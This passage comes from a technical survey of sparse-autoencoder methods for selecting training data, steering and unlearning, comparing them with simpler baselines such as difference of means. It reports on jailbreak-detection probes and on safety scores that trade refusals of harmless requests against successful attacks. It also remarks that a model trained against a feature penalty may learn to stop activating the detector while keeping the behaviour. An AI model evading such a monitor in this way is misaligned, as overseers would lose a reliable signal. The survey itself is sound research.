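Feature-driven data raised safety accuracy by 5.75 points over random synthetic data and came close to the result for 120,000 real examples. Safety accuracy is 100 minus the average of two error rates, the share of attacks that succeed and the share of harmless requests refused, so a model can improve its score by refusing less even if more attacks succeed. The gain came from a 15.5-point fall in refusals of harmless requests, which added 7.75 points to the score and outweighed the 2 points lost to a 4-point rise in successful attacks.

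Every error rate is a multiple of 0.5%, which suggests about 200 prompts of each kind. If so, about eight more attacks succeeded and the model refused about 31 fewer harmless requests. Only the first change is small enough that it could easily be chance. So the feature-driven data probably made the model much less likely to refuse harmless requests, with no sign of better resistance to attacks. This is useful for a general assistant, but a developer mainly concerned about jailbreaks would prefer the 40,000 real examples, even though training on them gave one of the lowest accuracy scores in the table.

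It isn't clear why feature-driven data had this effect. The features may have led to harmless requests closer to the boundary, or the two synthetic sets may have differed in some other way. Generating examples from randomly chosen safety topics, with the same rewriting steps, would help separate these explanations. The choice of model mattered little, since results were very close when Gemini 3 Flash replaced the GPT models that wrote the original data.

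### Choosing examples by their features

Selecting existing examples is cheaper than writing new ones, but one has to decide which features make an example valuable. One answer is to choose features that are prominent in the dataset. Swift and Psounis (2026), in *Follow the Features*, score each feature by

$$\frac{\bar a_i\, \lVert d_i \rVert}{H_i},$$

where $\bar a_i$ is its mean activation over the dataset and $H_i$ is the entropy of its non-zero activations, which is low when the feature activates at a steady strength. They take the top five features, replace the fifth with a random one for diversity, and keep the 100 examples that activate these features most strongly on their last token.

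They compared this with two methods that don't use an SAE. GRAPE picks examples that the model already finds likely, and S2L picks them based on how a smaller model's loss changes during training. The table gives averages over three runs.

| Training examples | Llama 3.1 8B, AlpacaEval | Llama 3.1 8B, Leaderboard | Qwen3 8B, AlpacaEval | Qwen3 8B, Leaderboard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full dataset | 0.31 | 26.85 | 12.16 | 42.58 |
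| 100 random | 0.00 | 24.13 | 12.00 | 40.80 |
| 100 from GRAPE | 0.28 | 23.85 | 15.60 | 41.10 |
| 100 from S2L | 0.55 | 23.99 | 14.77 | 41.07 |
| 100 from *Follow the Features* | 0.95 | 23.70 | 13.66 | 41.17 |

On Llama, the feature-based method has the best AlpacaEval score, but Swift and Psounis used 300 questions, so 0.95% is about three wins. The feature-based method also has the lowest Leaderboard score on Llama, below random selection. On Qwen, both other methods do better on AlpacaEval, and the three are nearly tied on the Leaderboard.

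The results may be weak because the chosen features are unrelated to following instructions. The same four features ranked highest in both datasets. The available labels describe one as the possessive "'s" and two others as numbers after quotation marks, while the fourth has no label. The labels may be wrong, since three of the four features had no example texts to check them against. But a feature can easily be common and steady without having anything to do with following instructions. Scoring only the last token may also favour examples that happen to end in a certain way.

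In *From Insight to Action*, Shi, Wu and colleagues (2026) test features before using them to select training data. They find features that are active on at least 80% of a task's examples, amplify each one while the model does the task, and keep those that improve its performance most. They then fine-tune on the half of the dataset that activates these features most strongly. This beat random selection and three methods without an SAE in all nine combinations of model and task. The clearest gain was in mathematics on Gemma 2 2B, with a score of 37.8 against 30.0 for the best alternative and 32.2 for the full dataset. On Qwen3 8B, the score was 61.1 against 60.5 for the best alternative and 60.8 for the full dataset, differences of only one to three problems on the 500-problem test.

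In reinforcement learning, the difficulty of a problem matters as well as its content, because GRPO learns nothing from a problem that the model always or never solves. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *IRDS*, therefore combine features with the model's success rate. If the model solves a problem $s$ times in eight attempts, they weight it by

$$\frac{(s+1)(9-s)}{110},$$

which is 0.23 at four successes and 0.08 at zero or eight. A second weight favours kinds of problem that the model often fails. They then select problems one at a time, so that a problem adds little if it resembles those already chosen. Single features were too narrow for this purpose, since each was active on only a small fraction of the problems, so they grouped related features into 256 clusters. They report leads over the strongest baseline of 3.9 and 4.0 points on two Qwen models and 0.5 on Llama.

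*Teach the Way It Thinks* (Jing, Dai and colleagues, 2026) included this method in a broader comparison, where its lead nearly disappeared. The paper's own method, SAERL, uses features to choose problems, order them and group them into batches. To choose problems, SAERL computes each one's policy gradient on a small model and projects it onto the SAE's decoder directions. It goes through the problems from largest gradient to smallest, skipping any whose gradient points in nearly the same direction as that of a problem it has already kept. Problems that the small model never solves have no gradient, so SAERL adds those separately. It then sorts the problems into ten clusters by their feature activations, orders each cluster from easy to hard, and builds each batch mostly from one cluster.

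The table shows average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks.

| Method | What guides it | Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | Nothing | 49.5 | 60.0 |
| LearnAlign | Success rates and gradients | 49.9 | 61.0 |
| CROPI | Gradients | 50.0 | 60.5 |
| Difficulty curriculum | Difficulty labels | 50.6 | 60.7 |
| AdaRFT | Success rates | 50.1 | 60.3 |
| GAINRL | Raw hidden states | 49.5 | 61.4 |
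| *IRDS* | SAE clusters and success rates | 50.1 | not tested |
| SAERL | SAE activations and gradients | 52.6 | 61.9 |

On the smaller model, SAERL beat the best method without an SAE by 2.0 points and reached a fixed accuracy in 42% fewer steps than GRPO. On the larger model, it led by only 0.5 points. One of the six benchmarks has just 30 problems, so solving one more of them would raise the average by about 0.5 points.

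Jing and colleagues also tested whether the SAE was needed, a control that many feature-based methods lack. They repeated the selection with raw gradients and the ordering and batching with raw activations. On the 1.5B model, selection scored 50.8 with raw gradients and 52.4 with SAE features. Ordering and batching scored 50.3 with raw activations and 52.5 with features. About half of the gap for ordering and batching comes from solving two more problems on the 30-problem benchmark, but for selection, features did at least as well as raw gradients on every benchmark. This is fairly good evidence that the SAE helped on this model, although they didn't repeat the control at 7B.

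SAERL's SAEs came from models with 1.5 and 1.7 billion parameters. The 7B model trained on the same problem order, so it didn't need its own SAE. Encoding all 103,022 problems took about one hour on a single GPU. Because SAERL uses the features before training begins, later changes in the model can't make them inaccurate, as they can when a penalty uses features during training. Qwen Team's steered loops lack this advantage because the feature must keep causing repetition while the model learns to avoid it.

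## How feature-based methods compare with simpler ones

Jing and colleagues checked whether the SAE was needed, but few other papers on feature-based training do. Other researchers have compared SAE features with simpler methods on two related tasks, detecting a concept in a text and steering a model towards one. In 2025, the simpler methods mostly performed better. Defenders of SAEs reply that the tests used the wrong features or evaluated SAEs on the wrong task. None of these tests used features in a training loss, so they are only indirect evidence about feature penalties.

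### AxBench

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested concept detection and steering on the chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, at two layers of each. Its 500 concepts per layer came from the published labels of SAE features. For each concept, GPT-4o mini wrote 72 responses containing it, and the Gemma model supplied 72 ordinary responses for contrast.

The simplest way to use such examples is a difference of means. Let $H^+$ be the residual-stream vectors from texts with the concept and $H^-$ those from texts without it. The direction is

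$$w = \frac{1}{|H^+|}\sum_{h \in H^+} h \;-\; \frac{1}{|H^-|}\sum_{h \in H^-} h,$$

scaled to length one. The product $w \cdot h$ detects the concept, and adding $\alpha w$ to $h$ steers towards it. The persona vectors used against emergent misalignment are built in the same way, from two sets of answers.

In the detection test, each method scored new texts for a concept, including decoys that used a related word in a different sense. AUROC is the chance that a text with the concept gets a higher score than one without it, so guessing gives 0.5. In the steering test, the model answered everyday instructions while each method steered it toward mentioning the concept. A language model separately rated the concept's presence, relevance to the instruction and fluency from 0 to 2, and the overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings.

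| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, a direction trained for both jobs | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature with the matching label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature that best separates the examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | not applicable |

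In detection, the SAE trailed the difference of means mostly because of its feature labels. When Wu and colleagues ignored the labels and picked the feature that best separated the 144 examples, the SAE's score rose from 0.695 to 0.917, only 0.025 below the difference of means. But a classifier that only counted words scored 0.914, so the test was fairly easy for any method that could learn from the examples.

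In AxBench, the difference of means steered better than SAE features, but both did far worse than prompting and fine-tuning. AxBench is therefore stronger evidence against steering with a fixed direction than against SAEs in particular. Choosing the SAE feature that best detected the concept didn't improve steering. The linear probe (a classifier that takes a weighted sum of the vector's dimensions) was among the best detectors but steered worse than SAE features, whether or not they were chosen this way.

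The choice of concepts both helps and hurts the SAEs in this comparison. Each concept came from an SAE feature's label, so the dictionary supposedly contained it. But a language model wrote those labels from the texts that activate each feature, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the labels often describe particular words and miss broader ideas.

### Why a fitted direction tends to win

Labelled examples can do more than choose a feature. They can also determine a direction directly. Write $\mu_+$ and $\mu_-$ for the average vectors with and without the concept. For any direction $v$ of length one, the gap between the average scores of the two groups is

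$$v \cdot (\mu_+ - \mu_-) = \lVert \mu_+ - \mu_- \rVert \cos\theta,$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between $v$ and the difference. The gap is largest when $v$ points along the difference, so no decoder direction can beat the difference of means on this measure.

Suppose that in the opening section's toy example $\mu_+ = (2, 3)$ and $\mu_- = (1, 1)$. The difference is (1, 2), and the difference-of-means direction gives a gap of 2.24. The three decoder directions give gaps of 2.0, 1.0 and 1.0. We can use labels to pick feature 1, but its direction stays 27 degrees away from the difference because picking a feature doesn't change its direction.

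An SAE is trained to reconstruct a model's activations on general text using few active features, without any information about which concept will matter later. Nothing in this training makes a feature match that concept exactly. In a large dictionary, one feature may be close enough, but if the concept is a mixture of several features, no single feature will be.

A large gap between the groups' average scores doesn't guarantee accurate detection, since scores may also vary widely within each group. A linear probe accounts for this variation, but on AxBench it did no better than the difference of means. Examples are also cheap to generate, at less than $0.00006 each according to Wu and colleagues, so a full set for one concept costs less than a cent.

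### Harder detection tests

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported on a harder task, detecting harmful intent in prompts that use unfamiliar jailbreaks. They had expected SAEs to have an advantage here. An ordinary linear probe can pick up accidental patterns in its training data. A probe restricted to a few meaningful features should be less prone to this and so work better on new kinds of prompt.

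The probes were trained on 4,046 prompts, using the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. Four jailbreaks disguised some of the harmful prompts. The 3,850 test prompts came from different datasets and used two other jailbreaks. Some test prompts only looked harmful, such as a request for synonyms of the key words in a dangerous question.

The linear probe had an AUROC of about 0.999 on the new prompts. A probe on the best single SAE feature couldn't fit the training data. About 20 features were enough to fit it, but they transferred worse to the new prompts than the linear probe did, the opposite of what the team had predicted. Further training of the SAEs on chat data closed only about half of that gap.

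Part of the problem was reconstruction error. A linear probe trained on the SAE's reconstruction scored 0.002 lower on familiar prompts than one trained on the original vector, but 0.048 lower on the new ones. So the SAE had discarded information that the probe needed mainly for the new prompts.

SAEs did help the team clean the data. A feature that responded to question marks was among the best at separating the two classes, because only the harmless prompts contained questions. The team fixed this before training any probes, so the linear probe benefited too, and the comparison slightly understates what SAEs contributed.

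Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, ran a broader comparison on 113 classification tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player. They trained one set of classifiers on Gemma 2 9B's internal vectors and another on SAE activations. They also tested both sets with scarce data, unbalanced classes and wrong labels, since a short list of meaningful features ought to help most under those conditions. The SAE classifiers did better on some datasets but not overall in any condition. Adding them to a pool of simpler classifiers did not consistently improve results either.

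*Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* reports that SAE methods repeatedly looked promising until the researchers found a stronger baseline. For instance, taking each feature's highest activation anywhere in a text sometimes beat a probe that read only one token, but it had no systematic advantage over a probe that learned which tokens to read. Some reported wins for feature-based training may also depend on weak baselines, because many of the papers compare against only a few alternatives.

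The DeepMind team decided to give basic SAE research a lower priority. Smith and colleagues said their own result wouldn't have been enough to justify that decision, and they also cited AxBench, the work of Kantamneni and colleagues, Farrell and colleagues' unlearning experiments, and known flaws in SAEs. They still expected SAEs to be useful for exploring unexplained model behaviour, but thought researchers had invested too much in them.

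### Random dictionaries

If SAE features capture a model's real concepts, a trained dictionary should easily beat a random one. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested this on Gemma 2 2B with dictionaries of 73,728 features. They compared fully trained SAEs with three restricted versions:

- With a frozen decoder, the decoder directions stay at their random starting values, and only the encoder learns.
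- With a frozen encoder, the encoder rows stay random. The SAE learns only the activation thresholds and the decoder.
- With a soft-frozen decoder, each decoder direction can move, but it must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random start.

The soft-frozen version did almost as well as the fully trained SAE. It reconstructed 79% of the variance in the activations, compared with 85% for the trained SAE. A language model using written descriptions of the features to predict which texts would activate them was right 88% of the time for the soft-frozen version and 90% for the trained SAE. On a test of changing one fact about a city without changing others, the soft-frozen version scored 0.73 and the trained SAE scored 0.72.

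These results are less damning than they sound, because a similarity of 0.8 leaves a lot of room for learning. A direction can meet that limit and still have a similarity of 0.6 with any direction at right angles to its starting point. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so the soft-frozen SAE is far from random.

The fully frozen versions are a cleaner test. They did clearly worse than the trained SAE at reconstruction, recovering about 60% of the variance, and at editing facts, where they scored 0.57 to 0.63 and the trained SAE scored 0.72 to 0.74. But when Korznikov and colleagues chose the single best feature for detecting a concept, random decoder directions matched the trained SAE at 0.70. Random encoder rows reached 0.65, compared with 0.50 for guessing.

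This is probably because, among 73,728 detectors, a few will match almost any concept by luck, and labelled examples are enough to find them. Feature-based training could also find good matches partly by luck, since most methods search thousands of features for the few that best separate two sets of text. A sensible name doesn't rule out luck, because even with random encoder rows, about 30% of the features had descriptions that predicted their activity with more than 70% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%.

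Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial data from 3,200 known features, some much more common than others. Three of the four types of SAE they tested reconstructed 71% of the variance but found only 7–9% of the features, nearly all of them common ones. The fourth, TopK, found 43%. The researchers present their findings as a criticism of how people evaluate SAEs, not as proof that SAEs don't work.

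### Features that read and features that write

One reply to AxBench is that it steered with the wrong features. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov distinguish input features, which respond to a recognisable pattern in the text, from output features, which have a recognisable effect on what the model writes. Amplifying an input feature may do little. They found that choosing features by their effect on the output, rather than by what activates them, greatly improves steering.

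Researchers rarely choose features by their effect on the model's output. According to the Qwen Team, the usual methods either compare activations on texts with and without the concept, or have a language model describe the texts that activate each feature. Both methods use only the input. AxBench also chose features this way, and its results fit Arad and colleagues' explanation well. The feature that detected a concept best was no better for steering, and the linear probe results show the same gap between detection and steering outside SAEs.

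Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) tried to give SAEs a fairer test in *Steering LLMs?*. They took posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their questions with topics such as "baseball", and measured how well each feature's activity in a post predicted each tag. They then used Arad and colleagues' score to drop features with little effect on the output, and kept the 50 best feature-tag pairs. On several forums, these features steered Gemma 2 9B about as well as LoRA had in AxBench (roughly 0.6 on the same model), though prompting was still better.

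Jørgensen and Hansen's results show that SAE features can steer much better than AxBench suggested, but their comparison with LoRA favours the features. AxBench started with concepts and then looked for matching features, whereas Jørgensen and Hansen kept only concepts for which they had found a good match. A developer who wants to remove a particular behaviour can't select concepts this way, because the SAE may have no feature that matches that behaviour well. Jørgensen and Hansen also didn't rerun LoRA on their new concepts. It might have scored higher on these than on AxBench's, as prompting did, perhaps because the labels were simpler.

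They also write that AxBench used a single steering strength for every feature, which would have lowered the SAEs' scores. Wu and colleagues say they chose the strength separately for each concept, so this probably doesn't explain the difference.

Jørgensen and Hansen's results give only limited support to choosing features by output. When they left out the output score, steering got only modestly worse, possibly because matching features to tags over a whole post already favours features for broad topics over those for single words, and a model can easily work a broad topic into an answer. They describe steering, even with good features, as controlled damage to the model, and expect it to be more useful in research than in products.

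### Concepts without a name or without labels

The position paper *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2026) defends SAEs on different grounds. It points out that steering, detection and unlearning all begin with a concept that someone has already named. Researchers can write a prompt or collect examples for a named concept, so SAEs face strong competition on these tasks. SAEs are more useful when the goal is to find the concept, as when a researcher wants to know which themes in a headline predict clicks. An SAE supplies thousands of candidate concepts to search, whereas a difference of means requires someone to specify the concept first.

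The toxic persona feature is a good example of discovery in training, because Wang and colleagues found it without starting from a list of suspect characters. After researchers find a feature like this, they may no longer need the SAE. They can compute a difference of means using the passages that activate the feature as examples, and train with that direction instead. Peng and colleagues don't rule out SAEs for known concepts, and they count Arad and colleagues' work among the encouraging results for that use.

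In a discussion of the DeepMind post, Sam Marks, who worked on *Sparse Feature Circuits*, defended SAEs on other grounds, arguing that the harmful-intent test reveals little about how well they decompose a model. Marks said the test measures whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few concepts, and that even a perfect SAE might lose to an ordinary probe. A DeepMind researcher replied that a large gap between the two still suggests the SAE had missed the right concepts.

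Marks guessed that only about 35% of interpretability's value lies in discovering unexpected problems. He expects more from cases where people know which concept is unwanted but have no data that isolates it. For example, gender perfectly predicted profession in the biographies used in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, so they can't provide a direction for gender alone, though a gender feature learned from general text might. The first tests of concept ablation during fine-tuning also lacked data that isolated the unwanted concept, so this is probably the best argument for using SAE features in training.

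It is unclear how often feature-based methods are needed. On the biographies, deleting gendered words worked well without an SAE. Another participant in the discussion doubted that the right data would often be out of reach if people put as much effort into getting it as interpretability takes. A language model can write biographies of male nurses for very little money. Marks also gave the harder example of separating a model's reports of what it believes from its reports of what it thinks the user believes. It's much less obvious how to write labelled examples for that, or whether an SAE would have features for it.

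### What carries over to training

Whether the detection tests or the steering tests are more relevant to a training method depends on whether it uses a feature's encoder or its decoder. CRISP and SASFT penalise the encoder's output, so the detection tests are the closest evidence for them. The steering tests are closer for concept ablation, which removes decoder directions, and for Qwen Team's artificial loops, which depend on adding one. Even the steering tests are only loosely comparable, because AxBench tested only adding a concept, while most feature-based training tries to suppress one.

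A direction that mixes several concepts is also less of a problem for detection than for training. A probe for harmful intent may combine many concepts that happen to occur together, as Smith and colleagues suggest theirs did. This doesn't harm detection as long as the combined score separates the two classes, but a training penalty on the same direction would push against all of those concepts at once.

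If the target set is virology papers and the retain set is Wikipedia articles, the difference between their mean activations includes the style of scientific papers as well as virology. Including style does little harm to a detector, but a model trained against the difference might get worse at all scientific writing. With SAE features, a developer can leave out the ones for style and penalise only the ones for viruses. Features could therefore compare better with simpler methods in training than in detection tests, though CRISP's poorly labelled features show that this depends on the dictionary.

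The opposite could also happen. The model stayed fixed in every detection test above, but training with a penalty changes the model to lower the loss, and it may learn to avoid activating the detector without losing the behaviour. A difference-of-means direction has the same weakness, and we can't infer from high accuracy on a fixed model which of the two would remain more reliable during training.

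The few comparisons made during training have mixed results. Principal components beat SAE features in CAFT, while BLOCK-EM's feature penalty beat persona vectors. But persona vectors are normally added to the residual stream during training, not used as a penalty. Comparing a feature penalty with that method changes both the direction and the training objective, so it can't show that SAE directions are better.

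### Controls for a fair comparison

To find out whether an SAE helps in training, an experimenter should change the source of the directions and nothing else.

- **The same data.** Every method should be able to use all the examples, including those used to choose the features. AxBench shows how much this matters, since access to the labelled examples moved the SAE from far behind the difference of means to just behind it.
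- **The same retain loss.** If the feature method also has a coherence loss or matches the original model at more layers, the baseline needs these too. CRISP's comparison with RMU fails this test.
- **A difference-of-means direction.** This should take the features' place in the same formula. For SASFT, let $w$ be the average vector on Chinese text minus the average on other languages, and let $\alpha_j$ be the average of $w \cdot h$ on language $j$. The control is then
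$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{control}} = \mathbb{E}_{j \neq \text{Chinese}}\; \mathbb{E}_{h \sim \mathcal{D}_j}\big[\text{ReLU}(w \cdot h - \alpha_j)\big].$$
It has the same kind of threshold as SASFT and acts before a Chinese token becomes likely, which the token penalty doesn't.
- **Random features.** These should be about as active on the training text as the chosen ones. Most features are inactive on most tokens, so a penalty on the activations of 20 features drawn blindly may be close to zero throughout training. If it has no effect, that says little about the chosen features.
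- **Chosen features from a random dictionary.** Here the experimenter runs the whole selection procedure on an SAE with frozen random encoder rows. The previous control tests whether selection matters. This one tests whether training the SAE matters, and after Korznikov and colleagues' results one can't take that for granted.

The same penalty strength can be weak for one direction and strong for another, because their typical values differ. A fair comparison therefore requires trying the same number of strengths for each method, repeating the training runs, and comparing how much unwanted behaviour remains at equal performance on everything else. This mostly adds computing time, since the difference-of-means direction itself takes only two averages to calculate.

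## Feature splitting and absorption under a training penalty

Even a comparison that changes only the source of the directions depends on which SAE the experimenter picks. A larger dictionary, or one trained from a different random start, divides the same concept differently, so a penalty on "the virus feature" can cover different text depending on the SAE. It may miss part of the concept, apply to unrelated text, or skip particular words. Researchers have proposed several remedies but tested some of them only on fixed models, and none solves all of these problems.

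### One concept, several features

Bricken and colleagues saw features split when they trained dictionaries of different sizes on the same layer. With 512 features, the dictionary had a single feature for base64, a way of writing data as strings of letters and digits. With 4,096, it had three base64 features: one mostly for letters, one mostly for digits, and one for strings that encode ordinary text. With 16,384, it had many more.

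The narrower features also differ in their effects. In the smallest dictionary, a feature for "the" in mathematical writing makes words like "denominator" and "theorem" more likely. In a larger dictionary, a narrower version for "the" in machine learning texts makes "dataset" and "classifier" more likely. Features can merge as well as split, so a narrow feature doesn't always come from a single feature in the smaller dictionary.

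Splitting is fairly easy to see because the narrower features usually have recognisable names, but absorption is harder to notice. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied features for the first letter of a word. One feature in an SAE for Gemma 2 2B seems to detect words that start with S, with an F1 score of 0.81 (a combination of precision and recall, where 1 is perfect). But it doesn't activate on the word "short", even though the model can spell the word and a linear probe classifies it correctly.

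On the word "short", a separate feature for that word is active instead of the main "starts with S" feature. Its decoder direction has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the probe's direction for S, about a fifth of the main feature's. But its activation is about five times as strong, so it adds a similar amount of the S direction to the residual stream. Ablating it affected the model's spelling of "short" far more than ablating any other feature. This effect largely disappeared when Chanin and colleagues removed the S direction from the feature before ablating it.

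The sparsity term causes absorption. Since "short" always starts with S, a single feature can encode both the word and its first letter, so the SAE can use one active feature instead of two and reconstruct the input equally well. Chanin and colleagues reproduced absorption with artificial data made from four known directions. When the directions occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. When one occurred only alongside another, the SAE's feature for the more general direction turned off whenever the specific one was present.

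They found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, and more of it in wider and sparser ones. Their count is conservative because it leaves out cases where the general feature is weakly active or several features share its role. However, spelling is an unusual concept, and features for topics may show less absorption. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence beyond spelling. In a small model trained on children's stories, a dictionary of 300 features had one for female words, including "she", "girl" and "Lily". In a dictionary of 1,000, the matching feature did not activate on "Lily", which had its own feature.

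### No standard dictionary

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) moved features between SAEs of different sizes to test whether a large enough dictionary would settle on the model's true features. Of the 1,536 features in one SAE for GPT-2, 657 had no close match in an SAE half the size, and adding such features to the smaller SAE tended to improve its reconstructions. The rest mostly described information the smaller SAE already captured, but in finer detail.

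Larger dictionaries are more complete, but their features still aren't basic units. Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the 49,152 decoder directions of a large SAE. It broke down a feature for Albert Einstein into parts including science, famous people, Germany and words starting with a capital E. The second SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, so these breakdowns are partial. Still, projecting out the Einstein direction would probably remove a little of each part.

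Even two dictionaries of the same size can learn different features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of SAEs on the same data in the same order, changing only the random starting weights. They counted a feature as shared if matching by encoder and matching by decoder both gave it the same counterpart in the other SAE, with a similarity of at least 0.7 each time. By this test, 30% of features were shared between SAEs with 131,000 features trained on Llama 3 8B, and 42% between SAEs with 32,000 features trained on the much smaller Pythia 160M. Across nine SAEs trained on Pythia, about 35% of features appeared in only one.

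If a developer selects ten typical features from one of the Llama SAEs, about three will have close counterparts in the other SAE. The second SAE may still contain the other seven concepts, divided differently, but a penalty built from it would push the model in different directions. Features that are easy to name are a somewhat safer choice, because features that appeared in more of the SAEs had better descriptions on average. SAEs with L1 sparsity also agreed with each other more than TopK SAEs did.

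These results weaken some of the evidence for SASFT, the language-switching penalty. Deng and colleagues found that the top Chinese and Korean features hardly changed across six SAEs for Gemma 2. But Google DeepMind told Paulo and Belrose that every SAE in Gemma Scope, its public collection for these models, started from the same random seed. If the six SAEs came from that collection, as their sizes suggest, the comparison varied size and sparsity but not the seed.

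Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, raised agreement between seeds by adding a penalty on the squared size of the SAE's own weights. On Pythia 70M, the share of live features that matched across three seeds rose from under 2% to about 35%. But roughly 90% of the features died. At one sparsity level, 1,699 of 16,384 survived, so the number of matching features grew much less than the share did, from at most about 330 to about 590.

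Steering with the surviving features succeeded 13.0% of the time, compared with 6.3% without the weight penalty. That excludes 115 of the 300 sampled features, which had no valid description. Jedryszek and Crook suspect most of the benefit comes from having a smaller dictionary, but they didn't train an ordinary SAE of that size for comparison. A dictionary this small may have more reproducible features, but they may also be broader, which would create a new problem for a feature penalty.

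### What a penalty misses

Suppose a developer wants to suppress knowledge of viruses. The target set contains 1,000 tokens about viruses, and the retain set consists of everyday health advice. The table shows how three invented dictionaries might represent the concept, along with CRISP's two selection scores. Every active feature has an activation of 4.

| Dictionary | Feature | Active target tokens | Active retain tokens | Count difference | Ratio |
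|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Infection | 1,000 | 3,000 | −2,000 | 0.33 |
| Large, with splitting | Viruses in people | 600 | 20 | 580 | 30 |
| | Viruses in animals | 300 | 10 | 290 | 30 |
| | Growing viruses in a laboratory | 100 | 2 | 98 | 50 |
| Large, with absorption | Viruses | 950 | 50 | 900 | 19 |
| | Ebola | 50 | 5 | 45 | 10 |

In the dictionary with splitting, penalising the top two features covers 90% of the target tokens. The penalty is zero on the other 10%, which are about laboratory work and may be the most dangerous part of the subject. The laboratory feature has the best ratio of the three and is left out of the top two only because it is rare.

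The small dictionary leaves no gap, but its infection feature is also active on advice about flu and food poisoning. If the developer applied the penalty to both sets, three-quarters of the penalty would fall on harmless tokens. Applying it only to the target set helps less than expected, because the same weights process both kinds of text. A retain loss would then have to maintain the activations that the penalty is lowering. CRISP's ratio test would reject this feature, but someone choosing features by name might not. The repetition features that Qwen Team decided not to penalise had this problem in practice.

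In the third dictionary, all 50 target tokens that the virus feature misses are the word "Ebola". The feature still looks like the best candidate in the table, because it covers 95% of the target tokens and easily passes the ratio test. Neither score would change if the 50 misses were scattered across different words. The Ebola feature has a count difference of only 45, so it probably falls below the cut-off. Training could then bring the virus feature to zero across the target set without ever penalising a mention of Ebola, and remeasuring the virus feature wouldn't show the gap.

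Absorption can also affect tokens where the general feature is active. Write $h$ with two coordinates, one for viruses in general and one for Ebola. An ordinary virus token is (1, 0) and an Ebola token is (1, 1). For the virus feature to be active on the first and silent on the second, its encoder row needs a negative second entry. With no bias, the row (1, −1) works. A penalty on this feature pushes $h$ in the direction (−1, 1), and the activation of an ordinary virus token reaches zero at

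$$(1, 0) + 0.5 \times (-1, 1) = (0.5,\ 0.5).$$

Half of the virus component remains, and the token now looks like a weak mention of Ebola. Real training changes $h$ only through the weights and can move it in many more directions, so the effect may be much smaller. But the effect follows from the shape of any encoder row with this kind of exception.

Projecting out the decoder direction avoids both problems. In Chanin and colleagues' artificial data, the general feature's decoder still pointed exactly along the general direction, which is (1, 0) here. Projecting out this direction removes the virus component from both tokens, whether or not the feature is active. Absorption should therefore do less harm to CAFT than to CRISP, SASFT or a clamp that applies only where its feature is active.

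### How the number of features changes the penalty

The choice of features also affects the penalty's strength. Write the penalty on one token as $w\sum_{i \in F} a_i$. With a plain sum, $w = \beta$, and with an average over the chosen features, as in CRISP, $w = \beta/|F|$. If $e_i$ is feature $i$'s encoder row, the gradient with respect to $h$ is

$$w \sum_{i \in F,\ a_i > 0} e_i .$$

Suppose every row has length one and $m$ of the chosen features are active. The gradient's length is then $w\sqrt{m}$ if the rows are at right angles to each other and $wm$ if they all point the same way. The next table applies this to the virus example with $\beta = 1$, where each target token activates just one feature of the split dictionary.

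| Penalised features | Target tokens covered | Mean penalty, sum | Mean penalty, average | Gradient length where active, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infection alone | 100% | 4.0 | 4.0 | 1 |
| Top two of the split features | 90% | 3.6 | 1.8 | 1/2 |
| All three split features | 100% | 4.0 | 1.33 | 1/3 |
| All three and 27 inactive features | 100% | 4.0 | 0.13 | 1/30 |

If the penalty averages over features, adding the missing laboratory feature weakens the push on the other 90% of tokens by a third. The run with three features may then unlearn less than the run with two because the whole penalty is weaker, not because the laboratory feature was a poor choice. CRISP's best biology run on Gemma selected up to 30 features per layer, so the case in the last row is plausible.

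Summing the penalty over features, as SASFT does, keeps it from weakening as the list grows, but two near-copies of one feature that are active together double the penalty. Deng and colleagues found that penalising several features generally worked better than penalising one, and part of that improvement could come from a stronger penalty.

Squared penalties, such as those in SOUL and BLOCK-EM, are smaller when the dictionary spreads a concept over several features that are active at once. One feature with an activation of 4 adds 16 to the penalty, while two features with activations of 2 each add a total of 8.

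### Penalising a group

CRISP, SASFT and BLOCK-EM already penalise several features at once during training, but they add up or average separate terms. A group norm would instead treat the features as a unit:

$$\beta \sqrt{\sum_{i \in F} a_i^2}.$$

If only one feature on the list is active, this penalty equals $\beta a_i$ regardless of the list's length, which fixes the dilution in the last table. Two identical features increase it by a factor of 1.41 instead of 2. Chanin and colleagues suggest such group penalties (the group lasso) for future work, as a possible way to train better SAEs, not the language model.

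A group norm still doesn't identify which features belong in the group. Leask and colleagues matched features by the similarity of their decoder directions, with a threshold of 0.7 for GPT-2 and 0.4 for Gemma. Such a rule would probably group the three split virus features, but it would miss an absorbing feature like the one for "short", which had a similarity of 0.12 to the S direction.

Finding those features takes labelled examples. One method, which Chanin and colleagues used to measure absorption, is to train a linear probe for the concept, collect the tokens that the probe classifies correctly but on which no chosen feature activates, and use ablation to find the feature responsible. But a developer with a good probe could use its direction in the loss instead, so the search is worthwhile only if the features isolate the concept better than the probe does.

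### Penalising a subspace

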